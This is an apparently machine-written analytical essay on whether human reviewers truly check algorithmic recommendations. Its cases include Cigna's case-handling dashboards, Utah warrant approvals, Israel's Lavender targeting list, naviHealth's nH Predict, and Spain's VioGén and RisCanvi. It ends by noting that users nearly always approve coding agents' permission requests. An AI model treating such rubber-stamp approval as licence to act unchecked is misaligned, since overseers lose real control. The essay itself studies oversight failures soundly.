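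In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients' Cases Too Quickly*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) examined the dashboards that Cigna shared with more than 70 medical directors in early 2022. These listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorisation, two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. Cigna said the handle time was the average its doctors took, but Debby Day, a medical director there for more than 16 years, said it was the maximum they were supposed to take.

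The dashboard also gave each doctor a score, which Cigna declined to explain. The reporters found that they could reproduce it for 87% of the doctors with a simple formula, and came within a point or two for all but one of the others:

score = (number of cases × minutes allotted per case) / minutes worked

Cigna told Day to raise her score to at least 70% or risk losing her job. By this formula, a doctor who worked 160 hours in a month and handled only prior authorisations would need to finish 1,680 of them to score 70%. That allows nearly six minutes for each, so she was under somewhat less pressure than the four-minute figure suggests. Still, some colleagues scored above 100%, so they were finishing cases in less than the allotted time.

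Four minutes is enough to read about four double-spaced pages at ordinary speed, so a four-minute minimum doesn't rule out a real review of a short file. Day gave examples of errors a hurried review might miss. In one file, a nurse had entered the mother's name instead of her newborn's, which Day believed would certainly have led to a denial. In another, the nurse recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the patient had injured a hip. A director who pasted in the nurse's prepared wording would have signed that refusal. Day and another former director said people called this habit "click and close". These are one doctor's recollections, and nobody has counted how many such errors her faster colleagues let through. Day said she and others asked how often appeals overturned the directors' decisions, but nobody would tell them.

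Cigna told the reporters that it forbids doctors to "rubber stamp" a nurse's recommendation and had never heard of "click and close". It described Day as a disgruntled former employee and called the reporters' copy of the dashboard inaccurate, without saying what was wrong with it. It also argued that a doctor in a hurry would approve everything, since denials require more work. Another former director disagreed, because the nurses supplied text that could justify a denial. Cigna denied tying pay to handle times, but in a 2019 email Day's manager had listed case volume among the factors that determined raises and bonuses.

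### Judges who approve warrants in three minutes

Fast and nearly unanimous approval also occurs where no software makes a recommendation. In the United States, police generally need a judge's approval to search a home, and the judge is supposed to decide independently whether the officer's sworn statement shows probable cause. In Utah, officers submit these statements online, and the system records how long the judge takes on each one, from opening the document to deciding. The published PxDx figures don't include individual times.

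de Figueiredo and colleagues analysed more than 33,000 applications from March 2017 to January 2020. Judges approved over 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and about one in ten took a minute or less. These times are upper limits, because they include any interruptions and the work of issuing the warrant. Many judges took too little time to have read the whole statement even at 650 words a minute.

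Judges and lawyers who saw early results objected that some applications need little reading. Requests to test a suspected drunk driver's blood, for instance, are almost identical to one another, and they are urgent because the alcohol is leaving the driver's body. Judges approved these faster, in a median of 1:58 (minutes and seconds), but leaving them out raised the median for approved warrants only from 2:50 to 3:11. The overall results also hardly changed when the researchers removed standard wording from the word counts and excluded near-copies of earlier applications.

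If judges read each statement through, longer ones should take longer. Among approved warrants, length and time were barely correlated (0.069), although length had a statistically significant effect once the researchers controlled for other factors. Denials took a median of 6 minutes and 54 seconds, more than twice as long as approvals, even though a denial could in principle be quicker because a judge can stop at the first missing element. The researchers infer that judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. Part of the gap may be the time it takes to write the reason that the system requires for a denial. Even so, the judges denied 2,195 applications, which they would have had no reason to do if they had never considered the content.

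The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how long a review should take or what share of applications deserves approval. According to Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review each other's work, they also concede that officers probably learn what judges require and adjust their requests, which would raise the approval rate even if judges were careful. KSL NewsRadio (2026) reported that members of Utah's judiciary dispute the study's conclusions. The researchers don't blame the results on poor judging. Utah has about half as many judges per person as the national average, and the judge on duty handles warrants alongside arrests, bail and protective orders. Reviews were also short before warrants moved online. A 1985 study of 84 warrant proceedings found a median length of 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

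A slower reading would catch some bad warrant applications but miss others. Before police killed Breonna Taylor in her home in Louisville in 2020, a judge had signed five warrants for unannounced entry within 12 minutes, including the one for her home. Investigators later found that the police had lied to obtain it, which a judge could not have discovered by reading their statement more carefully. But a careful reader could have noticed that the statement contained little or no evidence that Taylor or her boyfriend was dangerous or likely to destroy evidence, though the law required such evidence for an unannounced entry. De Figueiredo and colleagues looked for failures that a careful reader could have noticed by rereading a random sample of approved applications. They found some in which the review had clearly failed, and those cases are better evidence of nominal approval than any of the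 timings.

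## What reviewers were told to check and whether they could refuse

More time helps a reviewer only if they can see the evidence, are told to consider it and can refuse without being penalized. Two disputes are largely about whether these conditions were met. One involves Israeli officers who approved people in Gaza as targets for bombing, and the other involves American case managers and doctors who decided how long older patients could stay in nursing homes.

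### The check on Lavender's targets

Lavender is software the Israeli military has used to find members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. In *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described its use in the first weeks of the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The software compared surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with data on known militants, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People whose scores passed a threshold became potential targets, and the army usually bombed them at home. At its peak the list held about 37,000 names, most of them supposedly junior members.

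In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, and an officer had to cross-check the evidence against each one. For the junior targets of 2023, a senior officer whom the magazine calls B. spent about 20 seconds per person and approved dozens a day. He only had to check that the target was a man, because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, and he could tell from the person's voice. If the target was male, B. had permission to bomb him, subject to a separate check on how many civilians the strike might kill. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

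B. had to check only each target's sex, and twenty seconds seems to have been enough for that. At that pace, even 90 targets would take only half an hour of his day. Spending ten minutes on each person would not have changed his decisions if he still checked only their sex. The officers said nobody required them to find out why the software had marked someone or to look at the intelligence behind it.

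By the counterfactual test, B.'s approval was real for one kind of error and nominal for the others. He would reject a recommendation if Lavender had marked a woman, but nothing in the procedure would expose the mistake if it had marked a civilian man. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, men who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. According to B., most of the errors arose because a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. If so, checking that the target was male caught fewer than half of the errors, even when officers did it perfectly.

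*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes such hurried reviews to a likely mix of automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve many targets. B. described this pressure, saying that superiors shouted for more targets and that the army attacked people with lower scores on days when Lavender produced too few. But automation bias is a poor explanation here, since these officers said they were allowed not to look at the evidence. By their account, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the software's list wholesale, and in effect asked them to treat it as an order.

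The 90% figure is a weak basis for such a policy. Sampling error is only a small part of the problem, since a random sample of 300 would probably put the true share within three or four percentage points of 90%. The staff's definition of a correct answer matters more. According to the IDF (2024), Israel's military, a person is a lawful target if they belong to an organised armed group or take a direct part in the fighting. A civil defence worker employed by the Hamas government might count as affiliated with Hamas and still not meet that standard. One source said the developers had included such workers among the examples of militants used to train Lavender. The figure also applies only to the threshold in force when the staff drew the sample. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to mark police and civil defence workers, so its error rate at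 those times was probably above 10%.

B. still defended the method. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in the unit had lost someone on 7 October. Another officer said that junior militants did not justify the manpower needed to verify each one. These arguments, like Alan Muney's defence of Cigna, depend on the quality of the list.

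In *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up article in +972 Magazine, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objects to blaming the technology alone, because people decided how to use it. His objection is compatible with nominal approval. If the officers are right, the important decisions were made by the people who set the threshold and accepted that about one target in ten would be wrong.

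### The Israeli military's account

The IDF calls the media reports false. Its fullest account, published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, describes three steps. A trained analyst examines the evidence independently and identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In a statement to the *Guardian*, the IDF also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

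| Point in dispute | +972 Magazine's sources | The IDF | Record that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender produces | A score for how likely a person is to be a militant | A database that cross-references existing intelligence | The software's output for a sample of people |
| What the analyst had to do | Confirm that a junior target was male | Examine the evidence independently | Orders and procedures in force in October and November 2023 |
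| Whether Lavender's mark was enough | Yes, for junior targets | No, it can never be the sole basis | A log of the intelligence each analyst opened before approving |
| How the army weighed civilian deaths | A fixed allowance of up to 15 or 20 for each junior target | A separate assessment for every strike | The files that commanders saw before each strike |

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, war crimes researcher Elliott argues that the accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. He thinks the IDF is describing how it designed the tools and the procedure, while the officers are describing what people did with them under pressure. He notes that the IDF does not explicitly deny the 20 seconds. Much of its reply concerns what its directives require, and analysts can ignore a directive. The rules may also have changed. The IDF says it updates its operating procedure as needed, so an account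 from June 2024 doesn't establish what the procedure was in October 2023.

The IDF's denial that software selects targets "autonomously" does not address the officers' main allegation, which is that people approved Lavender's recommendations without examining them.

But the officers say not only that they skipped the examination but that the army allowed them to. If the army put that permission in writing, the IDF's description of its rules is wrong for those weeks. If commanders gave it orally, the IDF's description of its written rules and the officers' account could both be accurate.

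The two sides contradict each other on whether Lavender makes predictions, and the evidence on this point favours the officers. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold, and said the military had used it in 2021. Three people familiar with the systems also told The Washington Post that Lavender scores how likely each person is to be a militant.

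The newspaper interviewed more than a dozen people 14 months into the war, and they described reviews that varied widely in depth. Analysts had to vet recommendations from Lavender and from the Gospel, a related system, which took from three minutes to five hours. Two people said the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources or analysts to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male. That person thought halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said that "they sometimes cut all the work".

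This supports B.'s account of the male check, though the newspaper's sources are also mostly anonymous and could include some of the same people. It also suggests that 20 seconds was not standard for every target. An analyst who spent five hours on a recommendation had time to find evidence against it, and an investigator would need to know how the analyst used that time before calling the approval nominal.

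An Israeli spokesman quoted by SpaceWar, a military news site, said that every target needs the approval of both an intelligence officer and a field commander. These approvals could in principle catch what the analyst missed, but a commander who weighs a target's military value against the expected civilian deaths usually assumes that the target is a militant. Commanders may also have lacked the information to question that assumption. A former senior official told The Washington Post that analysts could click through to the data behind a prediction, but that the reports that reached senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. The official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew.

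Elliott reports that Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, claimed that lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected a target the software had proposed and sent it back. Elliott gives no count, so the claim shows at most that overrides happened.

Israel announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its air campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates generously that ten military lawyers were on duty to review them, and he finds it implausible that they could have done so diligently. Yet his figures allow each lawyer nearly 17 minutes per target, 50 times as long as B. took. In the comments below the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that reports based on unnamed sources should be treated with extreme caution. The strikes also took place before the officers say the army adopted Lavender's list, so their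 pace is poor evidence of how officers used it.

Records of rejected recommendations would help settle the dispute over whether analysts examined each case or checked only the person's sex. If Lavender was wrong about one person in ten and analysts examined every case well, they should have rejected about 100 of every 1,000 people it marked, most of them men. If they checked only sex, they would have rejected fewer people, nearly all of them women. The IDF's published accounts do not include rejection figures.

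It is also unclear how many strikes were approved after a check only that the target was male. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two before the army stopped it to save munitions. But others said the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's list about two weeks into the war, and that tens of thousands of names were added to its tracking systems some weeks later. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the logs of the tracking systems would show which is right.

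### A one per cent target for nursing home stays

The reviewers at naviHealth had much more contact with the people whose cases they handled. The company manages care after hospital treatment for American insurers, mainly in Medicare Advantage, through which private insurers provide publicly funded cover to older and disabled people. Its case managers, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, talk to patients, families and nursing homes. They also use nH Predict, an algorithm that compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of 6 million earlier patients to project how many days of care the patient will need. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020.

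Ross and Herman (2023), in a series for the health news site STAT, reported on internal documents that set case managers a target for these stays. In 2022 the company expected them to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applies to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm allots ten patients a total of 100 days, they can stay 101 days between them.

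The target leaves little room for patients who recover slowly. One case manager had 27 patients, including a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder and heart failure for whom nH Predict projected 17 days. If all 27 had the same projection, their stays would total 459 days and the case manager would have fewer than five days to spare. If one patient caught pneumonia and stayed an extra week, the case manager would miss the target unless others left early. The 2023 version counted short stays, such as those of patients who soon return to hospital, which would offset some of the longer ones.

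Former case managers said that missing the target exposed them to discipline, including dismissal, even when the patient was entitled to more care. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said that naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. Because of the late filings, her dismissal alone doesn't prove that the company punished people for disagreeing with the algorithm. Others said that managers suggested retraining for staff who repeatedly tried to extend care past the projected date, and that when a patient appealed and stayed longer, supervisors asked what the case manager could have done to get the patient out on time.

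The company also taught its staff how to answer objections. According to a training document, if a nurse argued that a patient could not safely go home, the case manager should reply in part that the projection was based on similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A naviHealth spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. Asking for that evidence is reasonable, but the wording treats the projection as right until someone disproves it, and staff were supposed to question the nursing home rather than the software's projection.

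UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth did not use a tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures, that it did not apply to an individual patient's care, and that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it. The company and its former staff agree that the target existed but disagree about what happened to people who missed it, which personnel files could show.

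### Whether the doctors decided

UnitedHealth's main defence is that case managers cannot deny care. UnitedHealth Group's court filing *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, may approve a longer stay but must refer a doubtful case to a medical director. According to the filing, this doctor then reviews the patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, and trains each new director for eight to twelve weeks.

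On this description, coordinators can override the algorithm simply by approving more days. The former employees, however, said they had to ask for extensions and usually did not get them. The company may have changed its practice since they left, or supervisors may have discouraged staff from using a power they formally had.

The former employees also doubted that the doctors judged independently. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that doctors had ended payment for patients the coordinators had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of these patients still needed intravenous antibiotics, which Medicare counts as skilled care. A supervisor explained that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth said the company did not know of these complaints and trains its doctors to read every document in a case.

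Cases like these can mislead anyone who counts overrides. A doctor who rejects a coordinator's advice to continue care may be deferring to the software rather than exercising independent judgement if the decision matches the date that nH Predict projected. An investigator would have to compare the doctor's decisions with both the coordinator's advice and the algorithm's projection.

At least one medical director did refer to the algorithm. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, entered a Wisconsin nursing home in 2019, and nH Predict projected that she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Records obtained by Ross and Herman show that a naviHealth medical director cited this figure when asserting that she no longer qualified for care. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself or go to the bathroom. More than a year later, a federal judge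 found the decision "at best, speculative" and ruled that she was owed thousands of dollars. Walter's insurer was not UnitedHealth, which did not yet own naviHealth, so her case is weak evidence about UnitedHealth's later practice.

The software could also affect a decision by a doctor who never looks at its output. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when they next review whether a patient still needs care. An earlier review creates an earlier opportunity to end payment. Even if the doctor applies Medicare's criteria honestly, the algorithm influences when the case reaches them.

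Denial rates cannot distinguish between these possibilities. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted that the insurer's denial rate for nursing home care had more than doubled in the two years after its parent bought naviHealth. The letter also cites a federal finding that the insurer denied 66% of requests for admission to rehabilitation hospitals, against an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. Yet UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those hospitals. If that is true, the insurer can reach very high denial rates without the algorithm, and the rise in nursing home denials may also have other causes.

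An earlier subcommittee inquiry found that insurers may have pressured employees to follow the recommendations of predictive software, although every insurer insisted that people made all final denials. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare whether that was still its policy and what it had done since October 2025 to stop such software from unduly influencing its clinicians.

### The records a court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce

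Patients and families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in 2023. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care. As in the Cigna lawsuit, a central question is whether a company keeps such a promise when a doctor approves a software recommendation.

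In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days to hand over:

- policies and training material on nursing home claims since January 2017;
- documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions;
- records of the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after hospital treatment, back to November 2017;
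- documents from the company's AI Review Board about its oversight of nH Predict;
- the names and contact details of the coordinators and medical directors who took part in ending coverage for 300 patients.

Herman (2026) reported that the patients had won the vast majority of what they wanted. But Elkins refused them the algorithm's source code, data and rules, along with the medical guidelines behind it, which she considered irrelevant to the contract claims. She also limited the request for names to 300 patients, after UnitedHealth said that thousands of employees had taken part in such decisions.

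UnitedHealth had argued that nothing from before July 2019 was relevant, because its plans did not use nH Predict until then. Elkins reasoned that the earlier records were relevant because they could show whether the company changed its training, incentives, discipline or denials when it adopted the algorithm. A change would not prove that nH Predict caused it, because naviHealth took over managing these cases at the same time. Still, the before-and-after comparison is better evidence than the denial rate alone, because the records could show what staff had to do and what happened if they refused.

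The lawsuit may show who made the decisions but not how many were wrong, so the share of errors that reviewers caught could remain unknown. Judge Tunheim limited the case to what UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents, and a court can find that the company broke a promise to use physicians without deciding whether each patient needed more care.

### When the person who knows cannot refuse

If the former employees are right, naviHealth gave the authority to decide to people other than those who knew the patient. Lynch described a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery who could not manage the stairs in his home when his projected discharge date arrived. Her manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had trained him to go up and down on his bottom, and the nursing home's director of rehabilitation answered that he wasn't safe on stairs. Lynch thought that Medicare's rules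 might not have supported a longer stay, so the refusal may have been correct. Extra time on the file would not have helped Lynch, who already knew about the stairs, but it might have helped a doctor who had not read the notes.

In the accounts from Gaza, the ability to check a recommendation was also separate from the authority to refuse it. Officers said analysts could open the intelligence behind Lavender's score but were not required to. The commander who could refuse the strike might not know that software had proposed the target.

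A benefits office could have the same problem. Suppose its reviewer had an hour for each case and both dates of birth on the first screen, but her manager allowed her only ten rejections a month. She would have a reason to approve the eleventh error even after noticing it. An auditor who looked only at the screen and the timings would conclude that the review was sound.

Such pressure is hard to detect in disciplinary records because staff who comply with a threat are not punished. A lack of punishments could therefore mean that staff are free to refuse or that nobody dares to. A rule change is a better test, such as naviHealth's tightening of its target from 3% to 1%, which presumably did not coincide with patients recovering faster. If coordinators approved fewer days beyond the projection after the change, and their patients were no healthier than before, the target is a more likely explanation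 than the algorithm's accuracy.

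## Whether near-total agreement only reflects an accurate system

Excellent review and no review at all can produce the same approval rate. Outsiders often argue from that rate alone because they rarely see the rules and threats that keep reviewers from rejecting recommendations.

### One override rate, several kinds of review

The formula for the benefits office's approval rate also gives the override rate:

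override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct recommendations that they override. Even if *f* is zero, an override rate of 1% could result from a system that is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers who catch every error (0.01 × 1), or from a system that is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers who catch one error in ten (0.1 × 0.1). Each of the four imaginary offices below handles 1,000 recommendations and overrides 10.

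| Office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Errors that go through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful reviewers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, inattentive reviewers | 100 | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Perfect software, mistaken reviewers | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Poor software, reviewers who reject at random | 100 | 1 | 9 | 99 |

In the third office every override does harm, and the results would improve if the reviewers went home.

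An independent estimate of the error rate rules out many of these possibilities. Reviewers can't have caught more errors than they made overrides, so

catch rate ≤ override rate / *e*

and the share of all recommendations that are wrong and still go through is at least *e* minus the override rate. In the benefits office in March, reviewers overrode 1.2% of recommendations and the recheck found 5% to be wrong. The catch rate therefore could not have exceeded 24%, and in fact it was 20%. This limit works in one direction only. If the office had overridden exactly 5%, its reviewers might have stopped every error or might have rejected 50 sound cases.

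Hospital prescribing software produces the opposite pattern, because doctors override most of its warnings about allergies and dangerous combinations of drugs. A high override rate does not necessarily show independent judgement, since a doctor can click past a warning as automatically as a caseworker clicks Approve. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 warnings are irrelevant to the patient and 100 matter. A careful doctor who overrides 890 of the irrelevant warnings and 10 of the important ones has an override rate of 90%. So does a doctor who dismisses nine in ten without reading them, and who therefore overrides 810 irrelevant warnings and 90 important ones.

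The careless doctor's catch rate is also 90%, since she overrides 810 of the 900 bad warnings, but she overrides good warnings just as often. When the catch rate *c* equals the false override rate *f*, which can happen at any override rate, the reviewer's decision does not depend on whether the recommendation is right. The careful doctor's catch rate is 99% and her false override rate is 10%, and the gap between these rates shows that she read the warnings.

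### Spanish police and the risk of further violence

Spanish police use VioGén, a system introduced in 2007, to decide how much protection to give a woman who reports violence by a current or former partner. An officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five levels, from negligible to extreme. That level determines the protection the police must provide. Officers can raise the level but not lower it.

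*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers keep the software's risk level in 95% of cases. Eticas, the Spanish algorithm-auditing organisation that published it, concludes that officers treat this level as more than a recommendation and let it replace their own judgement. The figure comes from a 2014 work by Zurita Bayona, which predates the current questionnaire. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that officials gave about the same figure a decade later.

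Officers are not allowed to lower a level, so they have to accept one they think is too high. Some of the 95% agreement is therefore compulsory, and the override rate can only reflect errors in which the software rated the danger too low.

One way to estimate such errors is to see what happened to the women. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a University of Valencia report on predictive systems, describes a study by Juan José López-Ossorio and colleagues, who followed 7,147 new complaints for about ten months. Police recorded further violence in 14.3% of cases. VioGén had assigned a medium or higher level to 79% of the women in those cases, and also to 65% of the women with no further recorded violence. For every 1,000 women, that works out as follows:

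| | Further violence recorded | None recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, high or extreme level | 113 | 557 |
| Negligible or low level | 30 | 300 |

It is unfair to count a level as wrong whenever the forecast does not come true. By that standard, VioGén was wrong about 587 women in 1,000, and its accuracy could not explain 95% agreement. But a medium rating does not mean that violence will happen, and a one-in-six chance of it may be a good reason to protect someone. The designers also chose to accept many false alarms so as to miss fewer women in danger. And some of the 557 may have been safe because the police protected them.

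López-Ossorio and colleagues tried to measure this last effect. Among 194 women whose cases the police had closed despite some assessed risk, 38.7% suffered further violence, compared with 13.6% of those who had police protection. Martínez Garay treats the result with caution because the group is small. The group also consisted of cases that the police had later reopened because of a new complaint, so it would show a high rate of further violence even if protection achieved nothing.

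The errors affecting the 30 women in the lower left of the table are more relevant. At a 5% override rate, officers raise the level for 50 women in every 1,000, which is enough in principle to include many women in this position. The totals don't show whether officers raised it for the right women.

A second assessor's judgments offer another way to measure errors. Judges can ask a forensic doctor to reassess the risk, and Martínez Garay's team obtained data on the 117 reassessments made between March 2021 and March 2022. The doctors kept the police risk level in 53 cases, raised it in 40 and lowered it in 24. If these cases were typical, officers would raise the level for five of every 100 women and leave it too low, by the doctors' standard, for another 34. They would therefore catch at most five of 39 underestimates, or 13%.

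The cases were not typical, since the judges the team interviewed said they request a reassessment when they have serious doubts, when the level is high or extreme, or when the violence is habitual. The doctors also had better evidence, because they could interview the accused man, who seldom talks to the police, and assess both his mental health and the woman's. She had often been frightened or in shock when she first spoke to an officer, and might tell the doctor things she had left out. The heads of two forensic units insisted that a changed level does not mean the police did their job badly.

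The doctors' risk levels in these data appear to come from the same VioGén form that the police use. If so, the doctors and police disagreed because they answered the form differently, not because of the formula. An officer who checks the software's arithmetic will find nothing to override if the mistake is in her own answers.

The officer who approves the level has therefore already influenced it. The two police officers whom the Valencia team interviewed said that nearly every indicator calls for judgement, for example about whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated. An officer who has made 35 such judgements may accept the result because it matches the impression she formed while making them. In a legal analysis of VioGén and RisCanvi, a similar system for prisons, Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias has led professionals to disregard their own judgement. High agreement is consistent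 with that argument, but one would also expect it from officers whose judgement went into the answers. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that VioGén performs reasonably well, but also that critics say some officers rely on it blindly.

Most public criticism of VioGén concerns women who were killed. The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. This is weak evidence that the risk levels are meaningless, because those two levels held between 87% and 94% of active cases from 2015 to 2021 but accounted for 56% of the killings reviewed. Killings are also so rare that any system will miss some unless it flags a great many women who are not in mortal danger.

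These deaths also show a weakness in counting overrides. Of the women killed in 2019 and 2020, 20 had previously reported violence. Martínez Garay notes that officers had raised the level in two of those cases, once from negligible to low and once from low to medium. A log would count both as overrides, but an officer can raise a level and still leave it too low.

The Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), so all of these figures describe earlier versions.

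### Prisoners in Catalonia

RisCanvi ("risk change" in Catalan) estimates, among other things, how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Prison staff enter the risk factors, and the software rates the prisoner low, medium or high. About a hundred of its 750 users are "validators", who decide whether the rating fits the data. Jordi Camps, head of a rehabilitation service in the Catalan justice department, said that validators reach the same result as the algorithm "in 95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. This is an official's estimate from an interview, so the true disagreement rate could be well under 5%.

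AlgorithmWatch cites accuracy data from a 2014 official report. RisCanvi gave a medium or high rating to 77% of the prisoners who later reoffended and a low rating to 57% of those who didn't. Of the prisoners it rated medium or high, 82% did not reoffend. These figures imply that about 11 in every 100 prisoners reoffended, and that the rating turned out wrong for about 41 in every 100. If validators changed five ratings in 100, they corrected at most an eighth of these errors.

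The estimate is rough. Eticas points out that the detailed data cover only 410 prisoners released in 2010, and the software has changed since then. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, a psychologist who helped create RisCanvi, told Euronews (2024) that since 2016 the software has distinguished between types of reoffence, which he believes reduces false alarms. A later audit by the Spanish firm Dribia, which had access to official data for 2015 to 2020, found no "serious discriminatory biases". This does not show that RisCanvi is accurate, since a system can be wrong equally often about every group.

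Validators also can't know the future, so it is unfair to blame them for every failed prediction. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using old cases, whose outcomes are already known. For example, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, asked people to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison for a new crime, with help from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. In such a study, an experimenter can compare each person's agreement with the software against what the prisoner did.

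It would be more useful to know which ratings the validators accepted. Martínez Garay's team found that RisCanvi is fairly good at identifying prisoners with a low risk of violent reoffending but much weaker at identifying those with a high risk. Careful validators should therefore accept nearly all the low ratings and question many of the high ones. Among 2,514 prisoners released in 2016, the system rated 72.8% as low risk, 16.7% as medium and 10.5% as high. Validators who accepted every low and medium rating but rejected half of the high ones would still agree with the software 94.75% of the time. So validators with a 95% agreement rate could be closely checking the ratings most likely to be wrong, or not checking them at all.

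A validator's agreement also does not settle what happens to the prisoner. Camps said that a low rating does not mean someone will leave prison and that a high one does not prevent release. If parole boards and judges often depart from the rating, human judgement has more influence than the 95% suggests, and their decisions would be a better measure of it. However, the Valencia report found that prosecutors tend to give great weight to medium and high ratings without considering how unreliable those ratings are.

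The agreement rate also covers only assessed prisoners. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. Validators had no rating to accept or reject in those cases, so missing assessments do not lower the agreement rate.

### When nobody can find the errors

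Researchers could at least compare ratings with later events in Spain and Catalonia, but they had much less evidence about Poland's system for sorting unemployed people. From 2014 to 2019, clerks at Polish job centres interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored the answers from 0 to 8. According to GISWatch, an annual review of digital rights, the total determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, reports that 2% of the unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Questions that sounded open had fixed answers, including 22 for the question about the main obstacle to finding work.

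In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal. Appeals are one of the few ways for an outsider to discover that a recommendation was wrong. Later results don't help much, because a person wrongly refused a training course doesn't take it, and nobody learns whether it would have led to a job. If clerks left 99% of profiles unchanged under these conditions, neither the ministry nor its critics would have the error rate needed to show whether the software was accurate or the clerks were passive.

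People can also disagree about what a correct profile would be. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* argues that the tool, supposedly neutral and purely technical, embodied values and norms about the unemployed. A second clerk who repeated the interview and reached the same profile would confirm that the first had followed the procedure, but this would not answer someone who thinks the procedure gives training to the wrong people. Defenders of a system can make its error rate very small by using the system's own rules as the standard.

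### Breaking the rate down

An organisation can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. If it hasn't, it can still learn more than the overall approval rate from its existing logs, provided they record who decided each case and what the software recommended. The same is true of logs from coding agents, whose permission requests users nearly always approve.

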